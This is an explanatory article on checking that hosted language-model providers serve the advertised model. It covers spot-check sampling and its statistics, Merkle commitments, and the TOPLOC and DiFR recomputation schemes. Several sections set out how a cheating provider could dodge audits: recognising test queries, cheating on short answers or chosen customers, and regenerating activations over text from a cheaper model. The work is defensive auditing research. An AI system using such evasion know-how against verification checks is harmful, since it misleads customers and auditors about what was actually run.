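# Optimistic verification and spot-check auditing of hosted model inference

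## What a customer of a hosted model cannot see, and what recomputing can show

Optimistic verification and spot-check auditing are two ways to check that a company running a language model for other people is using the model it advertises. Optimistic verification lets an answer stand unless somebody disputes it within a set time, while in spot-check auditing an auditor examines only a small random sample of the answers. These checks are needed because most customers use language models by sending text over the internet to a provider, which owns the computers and runs the model. Customers pay by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one.

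Suppose a developer buys access to Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers learned in training that define the model. The provider's price list specifies 16 bits per weight, which the industry counts as full precision. The developer sends a question and receives a paragraph of text and a token count. Many different computations could have produced that paragraph, and the developer cannot see which one did.

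*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers three ways for a provider to profit from what customers cannot see. The provider can run a smaller, cheaper model under the advertised name. It can keep the right model but store or compute its numbers with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16. This practice, called quantization, saves memory and computing time but changes the outputs slightly. Or the provider can run the advertised model faithfully and overstate the number of tokens.

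A provider that overstates its token count risks being caught when the customer has the whole text and can count the tokens. The risk is much lower with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Most large providers hide this reasoning but still bill for it at the output price. In an example call in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), the customer is charged for 2,624 reasoning tokens they never receive. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes both plain overreporting and a subtler trick, in which the provider secretly adds an instruction to think in as many steps as possible. The model then generates the extra tokens, so the count is correct but the bill is still too high.

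A provider can answer some queries with the advertised model and others with a cheaper substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes the resulting answers as a mixture, Q = (1 − α)P + αR, where P is the distribution of answers from the advertised model, R is the distribution from the substitute, and α, the cheating share, is the fraction of queries sent to the substitute. At α = 1, every answer comes from the substitute. At α = 0.05, the provider saves less money, but 95% of answers still come from the advertised model. Most of the difficulty in auditing comes from providers with a low α.

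### Evidence that hosts differ

Customers of open models can choose among many hosts. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 providers on AI Ping, a service that routes requests among hosts, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in the last quarter of 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested whether hosts of the same model run the same thing, using OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets a customer pin a request to a named host. They asked hosts of three open models for short random strings, such as sixteen random binary digits, 80 times per probe and host. The strings a model produces are not truly random, and their particular biases work as a fingerprint. A classifier then tried to distinguish the hosts of each model using only the strings.

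A classifier could tell the two hosts apart in 14 of the 15 pairs. It separated DeepInfra's 4-bit version of a DeepSeek model from a rival's 8-bit version with an AUROC of 0.97, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The only pair it could not separate (0.53) was two hosts that both advertised 16-bit versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

This does not show that any host deceived its customers. DeepInfra advertised its 4 bits, so a customer who read the label got what it promised. Two hosts of Mistral Nemo are more puzzling, because both advertised 8 bits and yet separated at 1.00. Zhang and colleagues attribute that gap to kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), but this explanation assumes the hosts' labels are accurate, which is what a suspicious customer would want to check.

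Model makers have started to test hosts themselves. Moonshot AI, which makes the open Kimi K2 models, complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that the model performed inconsistently across vendors and that customers had no easy way to check. Its test, documented in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service, looking at how each reply ended and at its tool calls (structured requests for other software to do something). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference on such statistics. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents a later, broader suite of six tests, including a long mathematics exam chosen because short tests hide the damage that quantization does. The suite took about 15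 hours to run on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot found the gap between outside hosts and its own service "widespread".

Moonshot sells access to its own models and gains when rival hosts look bad, but it also traced a good part of the early complaints to customers and hosts using the wrong settings. One well-documented failure involved no cheating. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer running Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. The model made 218 successful tool calls on a test where Moonshot's service made 1,286. The main cause was a formatting setting that vLLM silently dropped, so the model continued the user's message instead of replying to it. Fixing this and a second formatting fault raised the count to about 1,000.

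So behavioural tests can show that two hosts differ, sometimes with very little effort, but a bug and fraud can look the same from outside. These tests also describe a host in general and reveal little about any one answer. An auditor who holds the weights can check whether the promised model would have produced a particular answer.

### Writing an answer and rechecking it

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for how well each token in its vocabulary would continue the text so far. A separate sampling step uses these scores to choose one token, and the program appends it to the text and repeats the process.

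Most current serving programs sample by adding noise to the logits. Karvonen and colleagues give the rule: the program draws a random number gᵢ for each token i, multiplies it by a setting T called the temperature, adds it to the logit ℓᵢ, and picks the token with the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ. For example, after the text "The sky is", the logits might be 4.0 for "blue", 3.2 for "grey" and 1.0 for "green". With T = 1 and noise of 0.1, 1.3 and 0.5, the totals are 4.1, 4.5 and 1.5, so the program writes "grey". The program generates this random-looking noise from a starting number called the seed, so anyone with the seed and the same logits can regenerate the noise and will also get "grey". At temperature zero the noise term is zero, and the program always picks the token with the highest logit.

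Generation is slow because each step has to wait for the token before it. An auditor already has the complete answer, so it can run the prompt and answer through the model in a single pass and get the logits at every position. At each position, it adds the noise from the seed and checks whether the provider's token scores highest. The arithmetic is the same as in generation, but the GPU can process many positions in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times more tokens per second. A recheck therefore takes perhaps a quarter of the GPU time needed to generate the answer, which is still enough that nobody proposes to recheck everything.

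The single pass also keeps a disagreement over one token from spoiling the comparison of the next, because the auditor takes the provider's text as given at every step. If the auditor generated its own answer instead, one different word early on could make the two texts diverge, and the auditor would learn nothing from comparing the rest.

Recomputation requires the auditor to have the whole token sequence. If the provider hides the reasoning tokens, the customer cannot give them to the auditor, who then needs the provider's cooperation.

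### Why honest machines disagree

An auditor can't demand an exact match, because computers round, and two equally valid orders of adding the same numbers can give different results. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

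A GPU adds up very long lists of numbers in pieces, and the order depends on factors unrelated to the provider's honesty. Karvonen and colleagues name the type of GPU, its software version and the number of other customers' requests processed in the same batch. Mixture-of-experts models can have another source of variation because they send each token through only some of their parts, and which parts have room can depend on the other requests in the batch.

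These differences are tiny and usually leave the chosen token unchanged. But if the two leading totals at some position are 4.502 and 4.500, a shift of 0.003 in one of them can reverse their order. The model then picks a different token, and everything after it is generated from a different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same program at temperature zero, where there is no sampling noise, and got 80 different answers. Special kernels that fix the order of operations can remove the problem on a given type of hardware. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) object in *TAO* that this means giving up the chip makers' well-tuned libraries, and hosts with different GPUs would still get different results.

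Small differences between honest runs, known as nondeterminism, affect the single-pass check less than the 80 answers might suggest. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, the provider and the auditor agreed on over 98% of tokens when they shared a seed and used the provider's text as input. The auditor still has to tolerate some disagreement, so the check can miss cheated answers and flag honest ones. It flags a cheated answer with probability d, the detection rate per audit, and an honest answer with probability f, the false-positive rate. A coarse substitution, such as a much smaller model, makes d large. Quantization is harder to detect because the small numerical changes it causes resemble honest rounding.

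### Commitments and Merkle trees

Recomputing proves little if the provider can later change its claim about which weights it used or which answer it gave. The standard remedy is a commitment, a short digest that a party publishes in advance and that binds it to data it can reveal later but not change. Commitments usually use a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 output. If the data must stay secret until the reveal, the party hashes them together with a random number, so that outsiders cannot guess the data and check the guess against the digest.

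If a provider hashes a whole model into one digest, an auditor needs the whole model to check any part of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. For example, the provider can cut the weights into four blocks, A, B, C and D, and hash each one. It then hashes the results in pairs, so that *left* = H(H(A), H(B)) and *right* = H(H(C), H(D)), and publishes only *root* = H(*left*, *right*). If an auditor asks for block C, the provider sends C together with H(D) and *left*. The auditor hashes C, hashes the result with H(D) to get *right*, hashes *left* with *right*, and compares the outcome with the published root. If the provider sends an altered C, the outcome will not match. The auditor never needs the other blocks, and the saving grows with the size of the model. With about a million blocks, the provider sends only the requested block and twenty hashes totalling 640 bytes.

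The same construction works for other data. In TAO, one root covers the weights and another covers the list of operations that make up the model, and the provider commits to each input and output as it serves them. *CoIn* (2025) builds a tree over fingerprints of the hidden reasoning tokens so that an auditor can check how many there were. Because this count can include junk tokens, *CoIn* separately tests whether the hidden text is relevant to the question.

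A commitment prevents a provider from changing its claim later, but the claim can still be false. Anyone can check the claim for an open model by downloading the weights, computing the root and comparing it with the committed one. The public can't do this for a secret model because it doesn't have the weights.

### Who can check, and when

Recomputing requires the model's weights, so who can audit depends on who has them. Anyone with enough hardware can audit an open model, including a customer, a rival host or a consumer group. Only the maker, or a regulator or auditor it gives access to, can audit a closed model. A maker can audit a cloud company that hosts its model under licence. When the maker is also the provider, its own audit won't reassure outsiders, who need either a trusted party with access or evidence that doesn't reveal the weights. Yao and colleagues, who designed TAO for open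 models, suggest that closed services could open their commitments to approved parties. Guo and colleagues have the provider prove facts about the sampled answers without revealing the model.

One of the two families of schemes is the random spot check, in which the auditor examines a fraction q of the served queries, called the audit rate, either by recomputing the answers or by demanding evidence about them. Guo and colleagues state that a provider profits from cheating only if it cheats on many queries, and a modest sample will then probably include some of them. This works only if the provider cannot tell which queries the auditor will examine. Karvonen and colleagues point out that if an auditor always tests at temperature zero to avoid needing a seed, the provider can serve those requests properly and cheat on the rest.

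In the other family, optimistic acceptance with disputes, the provider commits to its answer and a challenge window opens. If nobody objects before the window closes, the answer is final. If somebody objects, the two sides enter a dispute game, a back-and-forth that narrows their disagreement to one small step of the computation. A referee with little computing power can decide that step, and a provider that loses forfeits a penalty S, usually from a deposit. Both families avoid generating a zero-knowledge proof for every answer. Such a proof is a cryptographic certificate that anyone can check without rerunning the model or seeing its weights, but it is still far too slow to produce for ordinary use.

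A dispute can settle whether a particular answer is accepted, which checking a sample of other answers cannot do. But a dispute starts only if somebody has rerun the computation and noticed a discrepancy, and Yao and colleagues assume that this challenger has hardware comparable to the provider's. An answer that nobody reran becomes final in the same way as one that somebody reran and found correct.

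## How likely a sample is to catch a provider that cheats sometimes

Rechecking a few thousand answers a day takes very little computation compared with serving a million. The chance that so small a sample exposes occasional cheating depends on the share of answers on which the provider cheats (α), the number of audits (n), the detection rate (d) and the false-positive rate (f).

### The chance of at least one detection

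Pick one served query at random. With probability α the provider cheated on it, and if so, the check flags it with probability d. A single audit therefore exposes a cheat with probability αd and misses with probability 1 − αd. If the auditor draws n queries independently, all of them miss with probability (1 − αd)^n, so the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − αd)^n.

When αd is small, (1 − αd)^n is very close to e^(−nαd). This falls to 5% when nαd = ln 20 ≈ 3, so about 3/(αd) audits give a 95% chance of detection. Guo and colleagues give the example of a check that flags only 1% of cheated answers, used against a provider that cheats on 10% of its queries. A 95% chance of catching it takes 3/(0.1 × 0.01) = 3,000 audits. This number is the same whether the provider serves a million queries a day or a billion.

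The calculation can also start from the number of times the provider cheats. Suppose the auditor checks each served query independently with probability q, and the provider cheats on k queries. Each cheat escapes detection with probability 1 − qd, so the auditor catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − qd)^k. This form suits schemes that fix an audit rate, and questions about a specific number of cheats, such as those against one customer. The earlier form is better for an auditor with a fixed budget of n checks.

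The two formulas agree closely when they describe the same situation. If the provider serves N queries, then k = αN and q = n/N, so both exponents equal nαd. If traffic grows but the number of cheated queries doesn't, a fixed number of audits becomes less likely to expose the provider. For example, 3,000 perfect audits have a 95% chance of exposing a provider that cheats on 1,000 queries out of a million, but a 26% chance if it cheats on 1,000 out of ten million. Auditing a fixed 0.3% of queries would keep the chance at 95%, but would take 30,000 audits at the higher volume.

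The exact formula for an auditor who never checks the same item twice is the one for drawing without replacement. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives it for a scheme that samples blocks of a computation instead of whole queries. With 1,000 blocks, 100 of them tampered with, and 10 checked, the auditor has a 65% chance of finding tampering. The approximation 1 − e^(−qk) gives 63%, and the gap shrinks further when the sample is a tiny part of the whole.

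The table is for a service with a million queries a day and 3,000 audits. The weak check has d = 1.3%, the lowest rate that Guo and colleagues measured for 8-bit answers sold as 16-bit ones.

| Cheating share α | Cheated queries a day | Chance of a detection, d = 1 | Chance of a detection, d = 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 1% | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95% | 4% |
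| 0.01% | 100 | 26% | 0.4% |
| one chosen query | 1 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

With a weak check, a day's sample is likely to catch only a provider that cheats on at least about 10% of queries, and Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats at least that much. If a substitute model halves the cost of an answer, using it on 10% of queries saves 5% of the computing bill, but using it on 0.1% saves only 0.05%, which is hardly worth the risk. This reasoning applies to providers that cheat to save money, but Jin and colleagues also consider a provider that plants a bias or a backdoor in the model, and such a provider might need to cheat on only a few queries.

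A provider that alters the answer to one chosen query is caught with probability qd, which cannot exceed the audit rate. Even with a perfect check, the auditor would have to audit 95% of all traffic to have a 95% chance of catching that one answer. But a provider that alters one answer every day for a year has a 67% chance of being caught by 3,000 perfect audits a day. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing repeated cheating than a single altered answer, though a large enough penalty S may deter even a single alteration.

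### When honest answers raise flags

The check also flags honest answers at rate f, which the analysis so far has ignored, so n audits of an honest provider produce about nf false alarms. With 3,000 audits a day and f = 1%, that is 30 a day, so a single flag does not prove cheating. The auditor has to set a threshold and accuse the provider only when the number of flags reaches it.

The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, shows how a threshold affects detection. If the average number of flags is λ, the chance of exactly j flags is e^(−λ)λ^j/j!. Cheated queries raise flags at rate d and honest ones at rate f, so λ = n(αd + (1 − α)f).

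A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. If an audit flags 1% of honest responses (f) and 1.3% of dishonest ones (d), a provider that cheats on 10% of its queries raises the daily average from 30 flags to 30.9. That increase is too small to notice among ordinary daily swings of five or six flags.

Guo and colleagues put f below 10⁻⁵ for their check, or 0.03 false alarms a day, and accuse a provider when it gets four flags in a day. An honest provider reaches four on fewer than one day in ten million. A provider with α = 10% and d = 1.3% averages 3.9 flags a day and reaches four on about 55% of days, whereas accusing at the first flag would catch it on 98% of days. Guo and colleagues use d = 1% and get a daily chance of at least 30%. They rely on checking over many days, since such a provider would have about a two-in-a-million chance of escaping for thirty days in a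 row.

They extrapolated f by fitting a statistical model to the extreme values, because none of the honest answers they tested raised a flag and a few thousand answers are too few to measure a rate of one in 100,000. If the true rate were one in 10,000, an honest provider would have about a 9% chance of being accused over a year at the same threshold. The Poisson formula also assumes that false alarms are independent. If an honest provider changed its GPUs and the new ones rounded differently, f would rise for every query at once.

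Daily tests do badly against a smaller cheating share. At α = 1%, with d = 1.3% and f = 10⁻⁵, the average is 0.42 flags a day, and thirty daily tests with a threshold of four have only a 3% chance in total of catching the provider. Adding up the month's flags works far better because it counts the days with one, two or three flags, which the daily tests discard. An honest provider averages 0.9 flags a month, and the cheating provider averages 12.6. With a monthly threshold of nine, an auditor would falsely accuse an honest provider less than once in a million months, which is no worse than with the thirty daily tests, and would catch the cheating provider 88% of the time. The flags that cheating adds grow in proportion to the number of audits, but random variation in false alarms grows only with the square root of the number of audits.

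At α = 0.1%, a month is still far too short. Over a year, an honest provider averages 11 flags and a cheating one averages 25. A threshold of 20 flags catches the cheating provider about 87% of the time but also accuses about 1% of honest providers. Cutting α tenfold multiplies the audits needed by about ten when false alarms are negligible, and by about a hundred when they dominate, because the number then grows as 1/α². Zhang and colleagues prove both rates for their text-only test.

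Pooling delays the verdict, and an auditor who checks the running total every day and stops at the first bad result will accuse more honest providers than planned. Sequential tests avoid these extra false accusations. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), which targets overstated token counts, updates a running score after each query and flags the provider once the score passes 20. This threshold caps the chance of a false accusation at 5%. *SLICE* (2026) uses a related method to put running bounds on α, and the bounds hold however often the auditor looks.

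### What the formulas take for granted

In these formulas, n includes only audits that the provider fails to recognise. If the provider recognises a third of the audits and answers those honestly, n falls by a third. If it recognises and honestly answers all of them, no number of audits will catch it.

An auditor can sample customers' real queries after the provider has answered them, or it can send its own queries that look like a customer's. Guo and colleagues use the second method. The auditor poses as an ordinary user, receives the answer with a commitment to the logits behind it, and only then reveals itself and demands evidence. The provider must commit first because, if it already knew the sample, it could prepare honest records for those queries and cheat on the rest.

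The timing of checks can still reveal a secret sampling pattern. In Jin and colleagues' scheme, the checks run on the provider's own machines, inside a sealed part of the processor. The provider cannot see what a check does, but it can see how often checks start and may adjust its cheating to match. Jin and colleagues therefore prefer to begin auditing only after the provider has submitted all its commitments. An auditor who cannot wait should change its sampling pattern often.

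The formulas also treat α and d as unrelated. In practice, α is the share of cheating among the kind of queries the auditor samples, and d is the average detection rate over the queries the provider cheats on. A provider that can choose which queries to cheat on will lower both.

### Cheating on chosen queries

Short answers are an obvious choice for cheating, because a check that compares tokens has fewer tokens to compare. Suppose half of all queries have short answers with d = 0.2% and the other half have long answers with d = 2.4%, for an average of 1.3%. If a provider cheats on a random 10% of queries, 3,000 audits have a 98% chance of catching it at least once. If it cheats on the same number of queries but picks only short answers, the chance drops to 45%. The provider also saves less this way, because short answers cost less to generate.

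Stratified sampling is the usual solution. The auditor divides the queries into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number at random from each. In this example, it could audit 2,770 short answers and 230 long ones. The chance of catching the provider would then be about 67%, whichever group it concentrated its cheating in. That is lower than 98%, but the provider can no longer reduce its risk of being caught by choosing where to cheat.

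A provider may also be tempted to cheat at peak hours, when switching to a model that needs less compute would free scarce GPUs. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms explained about 20% of the variation in its average score and, on their own, moved the score by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They mention server load as a possible cause but did not test it, and the evidence is weak because the study covers only one problem and one model.

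An auditor who samples in proportion to traffic needs no special defence against cheating concentrated in busy hours. If a provider cheats on half its queries in an hour carrying 6% of the day's traffic, α = 3%, and 3,000 audits with d = 1.3% have a 69% chance of detecting it, the same as if the cheating were spread over the whole day. Auditing only at convenient times is riskier. In the traffic that Li and colleagues measured, requests were lowest between 6 and 8 in the morning and highest between 3 and 4 in the afternoon, so a script that ran only in the early morning would sample the hours when a provider that cheats to relieve congestion has least reason to do so.

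Sending audits back to back also weakens them if the provider switches models in bursts, because neighbouring queries tend to reach the same model. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 80 queries and α = 30%. Their test caught nearly every cheat when the provider routed each query independently, but only 77% when it switched models in runs of about 16 queries.

A provider can also cheat only some of its customers. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) models a congested provider that can give some customers a weaker model, and finds that the provider never does worse by targeting customers than by degrading everyone equally. This result is theoretical and does not show that any provider does this. But an auditor who tests only from its own account learns how the provider treats that account, and other customers may be treated differently.

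Suppose the million daily queries come from 1,000 customers of equal size, and the provider always serves one of them a cheaper model. Then α is 0.1%, and with d = 1.3% and f = 10⁻⁵, spreading 3,000 audits a day over all customers for a year runs into the false-alarm problem described above. The auditor could instead pick ten customers at random each day and check 300 queries from each, which makes each flag stronger evidence of cheating. The auditor would reach the cheated customer only once in a hundred days on average, but would then expect 3.9 flags from that customer, compared with 0.003 from an honest service. If the auditor accuses the provider after three flags from one customer in a day, it catches the cheating within a year about 93% of the time, and the yearly risk of accusing an honest provider is about two in 100,000.

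This works because the auditor guessed the right grouping. If the provider chose which requests to cheat on by country or by subject, grouping by customer would help much less. Every extra stratum also adds a chance of a false alarm, so the auditor has to raise its thresholds or combine the evidence. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) studies how quickly sequential tests on several streams can reach a joint verdict. The auditor should also keep its allocation secret, because a provider that knows the long answers get 230 audits can cheat where there are fewer.

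### Auditing from text alone

A customer without the weights or the provider's cooperation can calculate the chance of detection in the same way. IRIS, the test Zhang and colleagues used to compare hosts, requests random strings from a service and marks each reply that would be unusual for the advertised model. In their theorem, the chance of at least one marked reply is again 1 − (1 − αd)^n, where d is the chance that a substitute's reply is marked.

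On ordinary text, the detection rate d is barely above the false-positive rate f. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple classifier on natural-language answers from nine commercial hosts, and it identified the right host no more often than chance. Random strings work better, but the result still depends heavily on the prompt. One experiment replaced the 16-bit version of the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model with a 4-bit copy. When the prompt asked for sixteen random binary digits, IRIS marked 42% of the 4-bit replies, so at α = 10% the formula gives 3/(0.1 × 0.42), or about 72 queries. When the prompt asked for a single number from a range of 100, IRIS marked 6%, which is no better than the false-positive rate of about 5%. Larger models were easier to check. With 4 billion weights, IRIS marked every 4-bit reply to the binary-digit prompt, which reduced the number of queries needed to about 30.

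The 72 queries give a 95% chance of at least one mark if the provider is cheating, but at f = 5% an honest provider would also collect three or four marks on average. To keep the rates of false accusations and missed cheating to 5% each, the auditor needs roughly 500 queries at α = 10% and nearly 40,000 at α = 1%. Text-only tests therefore need far more queries to catch rare cheating than frequent cheating, and a recheck with a tiny f works better when cheating is rare.

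Zhang and colleagues also ran a fuller version of IRIS, with a threshold, on 17 commercial models. They imitated a cheating service by mixing real replies from pairs of models. With 80 queries, the test caught 85% of cases at α = 30%, 67% at 20%, 30% at 10% and 11% at 5%, while flagging about 2% of honest services. These figures cover only the 218 of 272 pairs that the test could tell apart well enough. Many of the other pairs were closely related models, such as different sizes of Qwen3, the kind a provider might swap for each other.

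Requests for random digits are also easy to spot. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple filter that caught all 13 plain requests and three of four disguised ones, and a provider could use such a filter to dodge the test. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test for services that pass requests on to other hosts, and the test allows for a provider that recognises some of its prompts. It tests each prompt separately and combines the results so that a few strong signals can outweigh many results that show no difference, which helps as long as some prompts go unrecognised. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the test inside real work, for instance by asking for a short random string before the answer to a genuine question. They concede that a provider able to recognise any request for randomness, however worded, remains an open threat.

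## Recomputing a sampled answer with TOPLOC and Token-DiFR

An auditor who holds the weights can check a sampled answer by rerunning the model over it and comparing the results with what the provider supplied, which differs between the two main schemes. In TOPLOC, the provider saves a small fingerprint of the model's activations while generating the answer. In Token-DiFR, the provider sends only the answer, and the auditor must know the random seed used to sample it.

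### A fingerprint of the last layer

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called hidden activations, which each layer recalculates in turn. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, and the model computes its logits from the last layer's list. A different model, or a lower-precision copy of the same one, would produce a different list. A provider that saved the last layer's full list for each token, at two bytes per number, would store about 262,000 bytes for every 32 tokens.

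*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) cuts this to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token, perhaps twice the size of the text itself. The provider keeps only the 128 largest activations in each run of 32. The auditor needs their positions as well as their values, and a polynomial can encode both. Just as two points determine a line and three a parabola, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients. The provider treats each position as an x and the activation there as a y, then sends the coefficients of the polynomial that passes through all the points. At two bytes each, the coefficients take up 256 of the 258 bytes.

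The auditor runs the model over the prompt and the answer, finds the 128 largest activations in its own run, and evaluates the provider's polynomial at their positions. If the provider ran the same model, the polynomial returns nearly the same values as the auditor's activations. If the provider ran another model, many of the auditor's largest activations are at positions the provider never stored, where the polynomial returns arbitrary numbers.

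The auditor counts how many values agree in exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size, and measures the mean and median difference in the remaining digits. It accepts the answer if all three figures are within fixed thresholds. A digest such as SHA-256 would not work here because it changes completely when one bit changes, and nondeterminism rules out an exact match.

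Ong and colleagues tested their auditor on changes to the model, the prompt and the numerical precision. It caught every change and flagged no honest run. They say the method does not reliably handle 8-bit arithmetic, compressed caches, small edits to the prompt, or speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up inference. The 8-bit case matters most because using 8-bit copies is a common way to save money.

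Karvonen and colleagues blame TOPLOC's thresholds, which are the same for every model and too loose to catch quantization. When they trained a separate classifier for each model on TOPLOC's fingerprints, it could tell 4-bit from 16-bit copies after a few tokens, so the fingerprints contain enough information. *TensorCommitments* (2026) presents a rival scheme and reports that TOPLOC fell furthest behind it when the provider approximated one of the model's blocks instead of skipping it. The rival's auditor recomputes the block, while TOPLOC's auditor checks only the last layer's output, where the effect of a small error may have shrunk to the size of an honest provider's rounding error.

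### TOPLOC in decentralized training

Prime Intellect, where Ong and colleagues work, trains models on GPUs that strangers contribute over the internet. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-weight model this way. Contributors' machines answered mathematics and programming problems, and Prime Intellect's own machines used the answers to improve the model. This made the contributors the providers and Prime Intellect the auditor.

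Saving the fingerprints slowed the contributors' machines by about 1%. Prime Intellect checked a random subset of the answers, usually within a minute, and penalized and expelled any contributor whose answers failed. A formula based on each contributor's address and number of submissions determined which problems it had to work on, so it could not pick the easy ones.

Even with these precautions, TOPLOC's fingerprint proves only that the advertised model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A provider can write the answer with a small model, run the advertised model once over the finished text, and save the genuine activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this requires the computation the provider wanted to avoid, but they estimate that processing an existing text is three to five times faster than generating it. If the small model costs a tenth as much per token as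 the advertised one, the provider spends 30–43% of what honest generation would cost and passes the check. The provider needs enough memory for both models.

Jaghouar and colleagues knew of this gap and added a statistical check. When a model samples its own text, it usually gives the chosen tokens high probabilities. When a small model generates the text and a large one only processes it, the large model's probabilities for those tokens cluster near 1 and near 0, and the auditor looks for the cluster near 0. To catch contributors who stop early to save work, they also require each answer to either reach the maximum length or end on a stop token that the model gives a probability above 0.1. This rule must reject some honest answers, because an honest contributor's model will occasionally sample a stop token with a lower probability.

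Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) acknowledges that the original TOPLOC could not detect changes in sampling and introduces a second version, in which the auditor can regenerate the sampling noise. The paper also adapts the scheme to models too large for one machine. Several contributors each run a few layers and pass the activations on. If the final output passes, the auditor accepts the whole group's work. If it fails, the auditor replays the layers stage by stage to find the first contributor that went wrong.

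Prime Intellect then used this version to produce four million answers on 1,253 GPUs. *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports 37 penalties and a false-positive rate of 0.000925%. That rate is 37 divided by four million, which assumes that every penalty was a false alarm and every answer was checked. If some of the penalties were for actual cheating, f would be lower. If Prime Intellect checked only a tenth of the answers, f would be ten times higher, or about one in 10,000. The release describes no deliberate cheating, so the run gives no estimate of d.

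Checking was a median of 25 times faster than redoing the inference, compared with the three to five times that Karvonen and colleagues report. Part of the difference may come from slow generation, since the contributors' machines had to pass activations to one another over the internet.

### Scoring tokens against a shared seed

Token-DiFR checks the sampling, which TOPLOC does not. In the earlier example, which begins "The sky is", an auditor without the seed knows only that the model writes "blue" 67% of the time, "grey" 30% and "green" 3%, so any of the three could be the honest answer. With the seed, the auditor gets the same totals as before, 4.1 for "blue", 4.5 for "grey" and 1.5 for "green", so the honest answer is "grey". Another token could be the honest answer only if its total came within rounding error of 4.5.

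Karvonen and colleagues score each token by how far it falls short. If the auditor's winner is t̂ and the provider wrote t\*, the score is

(ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t\*] + T·g[t\*]).

This margin is 0 if the provider wrote "grey", 0.4 if it wrote "blue" and 3.0 if it wrote "green". The auditor caps very large margins so that a few outliers don't dominate, then averages the scores over many tokens. In some of the tests, a well-chosen cap cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

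Once the seed is fixed, the tokens serve as the evidence, so the provider doesn't need to send anything else. vLLM already lets a customer set the seed for each request. Having the customer or auditor choose the seed is safer than letting the provider report one afterwards, because a provider could search for a seed that happens to fit a short answer from a cheaper model.

Without the seed, an auditor can still use cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the answer's tokens are under the advertised model. Detecting quantization this way takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A 4-bit model tends to write slightly less probable tokens, but a provider can hide this by lowering the temperature a little. When Karvonen and colleagues tuned the temperature so that average cross-entropy matched, the test did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still caught the substitution.

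The tests used three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in up to 512 tokens per answer. The honest runs used 16-bit weights on one or four GPUs, with two types of GPU and two serving programs. Each dishonest or faulty run differed in one way, using 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, the wrong seed, or a sampler with a bug. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model need not recompute them, and storing it in 8 bits saves memory.

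A 4-bit copy of a model usually produces the same token as the original. With the same seed, the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B matched the auditor's choice on 92% of tokens, compared with 99% for honest runs. The auditor therefore has to collect evidence from many tokens. For the two smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, while detecting an 8-bit cache took 1,000 to 5,000.

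Karvonen and colleagues also designed a fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, that lets auditors reach an answer from fewer tokens. The provider and the auditor use a shared random number to generate the same projection, which compresses a token's 4,096 activations into a few numbers, such as 8. These projections roughly preserve distances, so the auditor can measure how far the provider's compressed activations are from its own. Activations differ slightly even when the chosen token is the same, so every token contributes evidence. In the hardest case they tried, an 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B with different GPUs on each side, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32 for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, though, it checks only that the model processed the text, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using it alongside Token-DiFR.

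### AUC and the detection rate

Karvonen and colleagues report that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, and that Activation-DiFR needs only 2. AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used earlier to compare hosts, is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest sample scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The AUC does not give d, because d depends on the threshold, while the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all honest answers.

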